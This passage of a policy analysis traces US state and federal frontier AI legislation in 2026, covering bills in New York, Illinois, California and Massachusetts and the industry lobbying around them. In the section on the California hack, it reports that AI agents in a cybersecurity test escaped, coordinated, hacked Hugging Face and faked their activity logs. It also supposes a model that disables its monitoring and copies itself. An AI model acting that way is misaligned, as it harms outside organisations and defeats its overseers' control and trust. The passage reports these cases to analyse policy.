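OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signing, telling the New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 in 2024 had been that a state was making the rules. By the time it praised the RAISE Act, the release ban was due to be removed and most of the remaining duties were about to apply to it in California anyway. Its support is therefore weak evidence of what it thought of the June bill. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for aligning the two laws.

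The new office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It made its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

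From January 1, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people the state can contact. This is closer to registering a business than to licensing a model, because the company does not have to show that its models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

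The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must publish anonymized totals each year, along with any changes it recommends to the act.

Hochul has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026). In September she also raised the possibility of a "kill switch" for AI systems, an idea opponents had attacked in SB 1047 two years earlier.

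## Illinois in 2026: a liability shield, a rival bill and mandatory audits

In April 2026, OpenAI was backing Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Anthropic opposed it and backed SB 3261, which would have required audits and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. In May both companies endorsed a third bill, SB 315, which makes an independent audit mandatory. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. New York legislators had dropped an independent audit from their own frontier AI bill a year earlier, before they voted on it.

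### SB 3444's protection from lawsuits

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4. The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power. Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met three conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
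- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report at the time of release that summarized its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

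The condition about recklessness mattered most. A company is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and ignores it. If it should have noticed the risk but didn't, it is only negligent, and SB 3444 would have excused negligence.

A developer that did not publish the two documents would have lost the shield but broken no rule. The bill required no audits or incident reports and set no fines. A developer could also skip both documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

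A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's code of practice or by signing an agreement letting a federal agency test its models. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept nearly the same two alternatives, and in March 2025 it had asked the White House for protection from liability. The bill's sponsor called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. The whole act, including the shield, would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

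### Who could sue after a catastrophe

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent and releases it in a Chicago train station, killing or seriously injuring 120 people. The chatbot's developer had published both documents and run every test it promised before launch. Three months after launch, an engineer accidentally switched off the filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons, and nobody noticed.

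Under existing law, the injured, the families of the dead and businesses with damaged property could sue the attacker, who probably couldn't pay. They could also sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, that it breached that duty by leaving the filter off, and that the breach led to their harm. The developer would probably argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. A court would then ask whether the developer should have foreseen such a crime, and a developer that had built a filter to prevent it would find that hard to deny. The plaintiffs might still lose, because courts have little experience with such cases, but they could bring the claim.

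They might also argue for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that fault typically does not matter when a company's highly dangerous activity causes harm (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It is uncertain whether an Illinois court would apply that rule to a chatbot. Another bill that spring, HB 5044, would have declared chatbots to be products and allowed strict liability claims against their providers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) testified in support of it in May.

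Under SB 3444, the negligence claim against the developer would fail because an unnoticed mistake is not reckless and the duty to follow the protocol covered only the period before release. The victims could still sue the attacker. The shield protected only companies that train frontier models, so the victims might also be able to sue a business that had built its own product on the model, and that business could have to pay for a mistake it had no way of discovering.

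If the attack had injured 90 people and done little property damage, the shield would not have applied, and all 90 could have sued for negligence. The developer would have been safer from lawsuits after the larger disaster. The shield also would not have protected the developer if a human hacker had used the model to cause a $2 billion blackout, since that involves neither a listed weapon nor a model acting on its own.

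### Anthropic's opposition and SB 3261

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in support of SB 3444 in April. Quartz (2026) reported that she argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. A spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

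Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and smaller disasters. But the bill would have given developers a lot of protection for very little work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators in other states draft AI liability bills, told Munis that its approach was "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

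Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a plan for preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk, and barred them from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. Companies running popular chatbots would have had to publish plans for protecting children from self-harm, other injuries and severe emotional distress. An outside auditor would have checked every year whether each large frontier developer was following its plan, whether the plan was clear enough to check, and whether the company's public statements might be misleading.

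SB 3261 would have let the Attorney General seek penalties from companies that broke the act's rules, but it would not have created new rights for victims. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable when a model harmed a child, but the text contained no such provision. On lawsuits, the choice was therefore between SB 3444's shield and keeping existing law.

| Subject | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
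| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety plan | Optional, in return for the shield | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Releasing dangerous models | No ban | Banned if the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Child safety plans | None | Required for large chatbot providers | None |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Theft of a model that injures nobody | No report | Must report | No report |
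| Independent audit | None | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 |
| Who sees the audit report | No report | The Attorney General, in full | The public and the state, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty for a large frontier developer | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Victims' lawsuits | Mostly barred for critical harms | Existing law unchanged | Existing law unchanged |

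### OpenAI disowns the shield

On May 12, about four weeks after Anthropic's criticism, OpenAI sent the Illinois Senate new written testimony. X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) gives the date, and Transformer obtained the testimony and published extracts. Niedermeyer wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and offered a path toward harmonizing with national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, she wrote, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework".

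Part of this explanation is plausible. Press reports of OpenAI's April statements quote it on consistency, federal leadership and access to the technology, but not in defense of the shield. The bill also contained the links to European and federal standards that OpenAI had wanted from California.

But the shield was the bill's main provision. The safety documents and the links to other standards were conditions for getting it, so without the shield a developer would have had no duty to publish anything and no reason to seek equivalence. It is therefore hard to see how OpenAI could have supported the bill for its contribution to safety while having no view on the safe harbor. OpenAI's request for liability protection in 2025 and the sponsor's description of the bill make it even less likely that the company overlooked the provision. OpenAI may have stayed silent about it, as Niedermeyer wrote,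 but it had asked legislators to pass a bill that contained it.

In the same week that OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield, it endorsed SB 315, apparently the first time it had backed third-party audits in a state bill. A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that OpenAI would do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. The endorsement was a real change of policy, because SB 315 expressly preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law".

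SB 3444 never got out of committee and missed its final deadline on May 22, according to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then the Senate had passed SB 315, which Cunningham later co-sponsored.

### How legislators wrote SB 315

On May 11, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, replaced the entire text of SB 315, an inactive bill from 2025. The new version took its title from her earlier bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). Transformer describes the new version as a continuation of SB 3261. It followed the California and New York laws closely but added an audit requirement.

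Edly-Allen's first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), specified little about who could do the auditing and required only that auditors follow "best practices". John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from doing the job, according to the newspaper group CNHI, and the draft did not rule that out.

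Edly-Allen filed a revised text on May 19. CNHI reported that the amendments drew on recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that had supported the bill from the start. The amendments addressed Curran's objection by requiring auditors to have relevant technical experience and no financial interest in the developer. A developer also may not make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's results.

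Other changes in the revised text favored developers. It moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028 and asked auditors to describe "material deviations" from the law instead of any instance of noncompliance they identified. The first draft let state officials read the audit report with redactions only where federal law required them. The revision also lets a company withhold material from officials to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity. Some redaction to protect secrets is reasonable in a published report, but it is harder to justify in a copy meant for the state's own investigators. CNHI does not report who asked for which change, so Anthropic can't fairly be credited with the stricter auditor rules or blamed for the redactions.

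The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, with only Republicans voting against it. The House passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Curran became a co-sponsor.

### The audit duty and the penalties

The Illinois General Assembly's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first crosses the revenue threshold, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on safety frameworks, public reports and honest statements. One of those requirements is that the developer follow its own framework, so the auditor must also check whether it did what it promised there.

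The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

A company that promises to run four tests and runs them can pass the audit even if it should have run ten, because the audit does not test whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, made a similar point to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, and said the next step would be outside judgments about whether models are ready for release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a vague promise such as "we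 may also solicit external expert input".

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The fines are small for the largest companies. In May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $47 billion, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about eleven minutes. Bad publicity from a critical audit may worry such a company more than the fine.

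In the nerve agent example, the victims could not sue the developer for violating SB 315, because the act creates no private right of action. They could still sue for negligence, and a published audit that found gaps in the company's checks on its filters might help them prove it.

A federal standard can take the place of the Illinois law only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's. The May 11 draft lacked this condition, but it let a federal standard replace only the incident-reporting rules, while the final law lets a qualifying standard count toward compliance with the whole act. An agreement to let CAISI test models would not be enough by itself, although a similar agreement would have helped a developer qualify for SB 3444's shield.

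### TechNet's objection and the split in the industry

TechNet, a trade association whose members include leading AI developers, opposed the audit even after the amendments. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee on May 20 that Illinois would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails". OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the bill.

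In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) made the same argument at greater length for NetChoice, another trade association. She told a House committee that companies would face fines unless they could find "non-existent auditors" and meet standards that nobody had written. She proposed that the state first study whether qualified auditors and standards existed. After the bill passed, Bos asked Pritzker to veto it or at least strike the audit requirement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

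The associations had a point about standards. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the established ones were written for other kinds of audit, such as checking company accounts. The law does not create a licensing system for AI auditors or tell a state agency to write the missing standards. OpenAI accepted part of this argument when it called for CAISI to develop auditing standards the same week it endorsed SB 315.

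The objection is weaker against the kind of audit Illinois chose. An auditor does not need a national standard for acceptable risk to check whether a company ran a test it had promised or published the results. The NYU Stern Center also argues that the wait until 2028 gives auditors time to develop their methods, and that the law will create demand for their services. Both arguments depend on companies writing frameworks specific enough to check.

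Some of NetChoice's testimony on SB 315 was about provisions from a different bill, SB 3261. Bos criticized a ban on releasing models with "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a definition of child safety risk based on emotional distress, neither of which is in SB 315.

The American Innovators Network, the lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, objected for different reasons. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, warned that start-ups with few or no lawyers would have to pay for audits. The law exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, but Kudon argued that AI companies would soon commonly earn that much. His complaint that Illinois was abandoning the idea of a single framework for three states was more persuasive. Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, so a duty in any one of them could affect the whole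 industry. But an audit does not conflict with the other two states' laws, and a company can have an auditor check the same framework it publishes in California.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which SB 315 would cover, supported the bill and told legislators they could accept an audit. Their support undercut the claim that nobody could comply. Associations speaking for the wider industry said an audit was premature or impossible. They may have been representing members that disagreed with OpenAI and Anthropic, or worrying about what states would require next. NetChoice said in its testimony that its views were not necessarily those of its members, so the testimony does not show where Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI stood.

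### How much competition between the companies explains

Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic to look responsible may have given Illinois a stronger law. The timing fits this explanation, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic's attack turned a little-known bill into a public test of the two companies' attitudes to safety, and within a month OpenAI had disowned the liability shield and endorsed audits.

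But OpenAI had other reasons to change course. Law professors and safety advocates were also attacking SB 3444, and experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. OpenAI also wanted states to pass similar laws that could lead to a national standard. Niedermeyer had told senators in April that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel". SB 315 suited that goal much better than SB 3444, because neither California nor New York had a liability shield.

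Competition explains less about where the audit provision came from. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had proposed yearly third-party audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* in February 2025, more than a year before the companies' dispute. SB 3261 already included an audit provision when Anthropic endorsed it.

The companies may have done more to keep the audit in the bill. New York's audit requirement was dropped before the vote, and California lawmakers removed theirs after opponents objected. The Illinois requirement survived a similar campaign by trade associations, and the most obvious difference is that two leading developers publicly supported it. Legislators might have kept it without that support, because they were worried about new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had said was too dangerous to release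 to the public, and nobody in the House voted against the bill. But Republicans had doubts about the audit at first, and the companies' support probably made it easier for them to accept.

The companies also risked little by endorsing SB 315. Transformer took their endorsements as a sign that they did not expect compliance to be onerous, and the bill's text supports that view. The bill is stronger than the California and New York laws but weaker in several ways than SB 3261, which Anthropic had backed in April. SB 315 has no child safety rules, and it does not let the Attorney General read a full audit report or update the law's definitions. It also lacks SB 3261's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which would have constrained both companies far more than an audit.

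## OpenAI's "reverse federalism" and the state bills after July 2026

Nine days after Illinois made audits mandatory, OpenAI published *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), in which its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argued that states should pass frontier laws that "mirror one another" until they add up to a national standard. OpenAI calls this reverse federalism. Within six weeks, the company asked California for a stricter law because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems and state law had not required anyone to report the break-in.

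### What Lehane asked states to do, and not to do

Lehane invited states to require frontier developers to adopt a safety framework with published risk assessments, report serious incidents, and undergo independent audits. Only Illinois required all three, so a state that took his advice would go further than California or New York had. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had told California to leave frontier safety to Congress. Lehane also welcomed state laws on youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.

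He then asked states to stop there. He wrote that they should not manage "significant national security risks" or carry out "highly technical reviews", because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. He warned that provisions beyond the three core elements, which legislators often add to win votes, could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws.

Taken literally, that warning covers provisions that states had already passed. Lehane's list for the states includes neither California's whistleblower protections nor New York's office that can write new rules for developers. But he wanted whistleblower protections and strong security standards in a federal law, so he objected less to these rules than to states adding them one at a time.

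The argument is also inconsistent about Illinois. Its legislators added an audit to the shared rules, which was policy creep too by Lehane's test, but he described it as a complement to the earlier laws. States have no obvious way to tell in advance which new requirements OpenAI will regard as complements and which as creep.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, disliked the slogan. "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me," he wrote in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He has a point, since states have often acted before Congress. OpenAI's version is unusual because it asks all states to adopt the same standard and go no further. This resembles a federal ceiling, except that any state can ignore it.

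### Massachusetts and the outside evaluators

Anthropic wanted the next state to go further than Illinois. The Massachusetts Senate was considering an economic development bill that included frontier AI rules. The rules would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which drew on reporting by The Information. Anthropic and safety groups supported the proposal, while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

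The Illinois auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, while the Massachusetts evaluators would assess the model itself. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It runs the test, finds that the model is little help, and publishes the result. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the developer had kept its promise. But the test may have been too weak to reveal the danger, or the developer may have made little effort to draw out what the model could do. A Massachusetts evaluator could therefore still conclude that the model was dangerous.

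An evaluation every four months would cover most new models fairly soon after release, while a yearly audit could come many months later. PYMNTS describes a duty to commission these assessments but mentions no power to block a release, so the proposal seems milder in that respect than SB 1047 or the Illinois bill that Anthropic had backed in April.

In July, Senator Rush offered an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that would require each large frontier developer to publish a report with an overall assessment of the catastrophic risks.

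Anthropic also campaigned outside the legislature by sponsoring a poll, scheduled for release on July 20, that found broad support for state rules on catastrophic risk, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The summary, MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), refers directly to the legislation then before lawmakers. A poll paid for by one side is weak evidence of what voters want, but it shows that Anthropic was spending money to build support for a state law.

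OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. It made the request in letters on August 18 and 19 to Senator Barry Finegold and the conference committee, the legislators who would decide whether the language survived. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), another summary of The Information's reporting. In September, OpenAI said it had supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. That is consistent with the letters, because an Illinois-style audit would not involve testing the models.

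In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane gave OpenAI's reasons for preferring federal technical assessments. He wrote that Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. This concern is serious because someone testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may need a version without its usual filters, and a leak could do great harm. His July argument about state expertise is weaker for Massachusetts, where private specialists would do the testing, but the state would still need a way to tell which specialists were competent and could keep a secret.

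### The hack that California's law did not cover

In late July, after Lehane's first statement, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

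California's SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold." Most of the law's reporting duties did not apply because nobody was hurt. Its clause on deceptive models seems closer to covering the hack, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but that clause is also narrow. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

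Scott Wiener said he believed SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed, would have covered the hack. Governor Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 to address frontier AI and that the law "was designed to be updated".

OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose, so it largely controlled what outsiders could learn. It gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, but limited their inquiry to 18 days in June and July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin praised their report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when". A state could set the scope of such an inquiry by law, which is one argument for compulsory outside evaluation.

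On August 21, two days after its last letter to Massachusetts, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team proposed extending the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would also require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law.

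In September, Lehane described a related disclosure rule that he said OpenAI had also advocated in California. It would require developers to give prompt written notice to any organization whose security their models had bypassed during development or evaluation, if the models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. As he described it, the rule would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the hack, but it would not have required OpenAI to tell the state or the public.

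It would also miss an escape that stayed within the developer's own network. Suppose a model in training switches off its monitoring software and copies itself to another of the company's servers, and the company finds the copy a week later. The developer has lost control of the model for that week, but nobody is entitled to a notice because no other organization has lost anything. SB 53 might require a report to the state, but only if the model had deceived its developer and materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI's proposed security duties could make such an escape less likely but would not ensure that officials heard about one.

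There is no sign that legislators adopted OpenAI's amendments. The company made the request in the final days of the session, and Politico, as summarized by The Next Web, questioned whether there was enough time. On September 9, when the legislature's bills were already on their way to Newsom, Lehane was still writing that companies "should be required" to give notice of these hacks.

### The four bills OpenAI endorsed

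That same day, Lehane endorsed four other California bills. All had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed every one of them.

| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties | Signed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | Sets up a system for designating independent organizations that can assess the safety of AI models | The organizations that seek designation | September 9 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and sets standards for their independence and transparency | Auditors | September 9 |
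| SB 1119 | Requires time limits for minors, parental controls and safety plans for companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening of customers and orders for synthetic genetic material | Gene-synthesis companies and makers of benchtop synthesis machines | September 30 |

SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require frontier developers to undergo audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of SB 813's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers instead to the state's "new audit requirements". AB 1405 regulates people who carry out state-required checks of a company's internal controls, processes or systems, and SB 53 requires no such check. From January 1,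 2029, they must register before doing this work, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The two laws could still help Illinois by partly addressing the trade associations' complaint about missing standards and auditors. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, a year before the first Illinois audits are due, and provides for working groups to identify safety standards. The AB 1405 registry may come too late for the first audits, and Illinois does not have to use California's system.

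BSA, the software trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. Lehane had made a similar argument about state laws in July. In September he still preferred federal rules for technical assessments, but he was willing to let California start without them. StateScoop and Xinhua report no position on the two bills from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

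SB 1119 will probably cost OpenAI the most. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. A chatbot's operator must alert a child's parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be held liable for failing to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Lehane wrote that the bill also requires age checks, risk assessments and independent audits. OpenAI (2026) had already told Newsom in an August 28 letter that it strongly supported the bill.

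AB 1864 will require gene-synthesis companies to verify who their customers are and check what they are sending out, according to Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Someone who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack might still need to buy genetic material or a machine that makes it. Lehane called the requirement a safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats. Because it places the burden on another industry, OpenAI's support is weak evidence of what rules it would accept for itself.

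OpenAI's September endorsement earns it little credit for the four laws. The Assembly had passed SB 813 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and Newsom signed that bill and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI announced its support. The letter on SB 1119 came earlier and might have reassured him, although Lecher says that bill had broad support.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI's explanation is that the technology changed. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past and said it had reconsidered them "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". This explanation fits the August request best. The hack had exposed a gap in SB 53, and OpenAI proposed a rule aimed at it that would have applied to OpenAI's own conduct. Calvin welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new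 to policymakers, and he thought it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI.

OpenAI still opposed some stricter rules after the hack. In the same week that it asked California for more monitoring, it urged Massachusetts to drop the outside evaluations. Both measures address the risk that a developer misjudges its own models, but OpenAI's California proposal would have the developer do the monitoring, while Massachusetts would give part of the work to outside evaluators.

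Other critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to hinder competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, argued that the August proposals could create a regulatory "moat" by making newer companies pay for more staff, technology and internal review. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. It also points out that OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

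The objection that the rules would protect OpenAI from competition is weak as long as they cover only the largest developers. SB 53 already places most of its duties on large frontier developers, and Lehane wanted federal requirements to apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to start-ups. Kimura's concern depends partly on the rules later being extended to more companies. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

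A stronger version of the objection concerns OpenAI's large rivals. By late August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A competitor that kept training could catch up. An employee of Google DeepMind told Business Insider that only the leaders were in a position to slow down, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" A law that made every large developer pay for monitoring would reduce this disadvantage, whether OpenAI's motive was commercial or a sincere concern for safety.

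Public relations probably explains much of the timing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the hack and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on August 3, but OpenAI waited 18 days, until there was hardly time to amend the law, and then endorsed four bills that had already passed. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered the cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

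The company also made its record look more consistent than it was. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had "supported" SB 53, but the company had praised the law only after Newsom signed it. Calvin called a similar claim in August "a little funny". Some press accounts make the opposite mistake and say OpenAI fought the bill, which it never formally opposed.

Miles Brundage, who ran policy research at OpenAI and now leads a verification institute, made a broader criticism in the Guardian: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI answers that more capable models justify stricter rules. That could explain why it changed its mind on monitoring, but not why it still opposed the Massachusetts evaluations.

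Preparation for a federal law is a better explanation. Lehane said openly that matching state laws could create a baseline for Congress to "ultimately codify", and that OpenAI wanted technical assessments to be a federal job. If Congress copies what the largest states have done, OpenAI has a reason to support state rules it could accept nationally and to oppose the rest. Massachusetts could have set an awkward precedent for OpenAI by requiring outside evaluation of the models themselves.

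Lehane became more flexible over the summer. In July he warned states about policy creep, but in September he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acted. He did not say whether they could keep raising it afterward. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's president was meanwhile backing super PACs that wanted a national framework to override state rules. If Congress made the shared state rules a ceiling, no state could later add the evaluations that Anthropic supported in Massachusetts.

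## Negotiating a federal law in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a detailed proposal for replacing the state frontier laws. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and place federal safety duties on the largest developers. OpenAI began promoting reverse federalism several weeks later.

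The text was a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Four other House members, two from each party, helped release it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan said she agreed because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

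### Which state laws would survive

The proposed *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban covers all AI models, while most of the federal safety duties apply only to companies that train frontier models. For example, a state law on how companies train résumé-screening software would lapse, and no federal rule would replace it.

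"Development" means what a developer does to a model before deployment, from choosing training objectives to deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens "upon or after" deployment. Laws of general application and common-law claims such as negligence would survive, so the victims in the Chicago nerve agent example could still sue the chatbot's developer.

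According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of its SB 942, on watermarking. It would preserve state rules on using AI products, along with general laws on subjects such as civil rights, labor, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

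Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Either way the state loses its own law, but Congress would replace the three frontier laws with similar federal duties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in force, but Trahan's office lists it among the laws the draft would federalize.

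The line between development and deployment is also not always clear. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new model, and a court might treat publishing it as part of deployment, which states could still regulate. The watermarking law requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video that their products generate. Those marks appear in the output of a model already in use, so the exception for deployment would seem to protect the law, but Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt part of it. If one of the sponsors reads "development" that broadly, companies challenging other state laws will too.

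### One duty that would lapse

AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. It has no size threshold, so it covers start-ups as well as the largest companies. xAI sued over the law in December 2025, and a district court later refused to block it.

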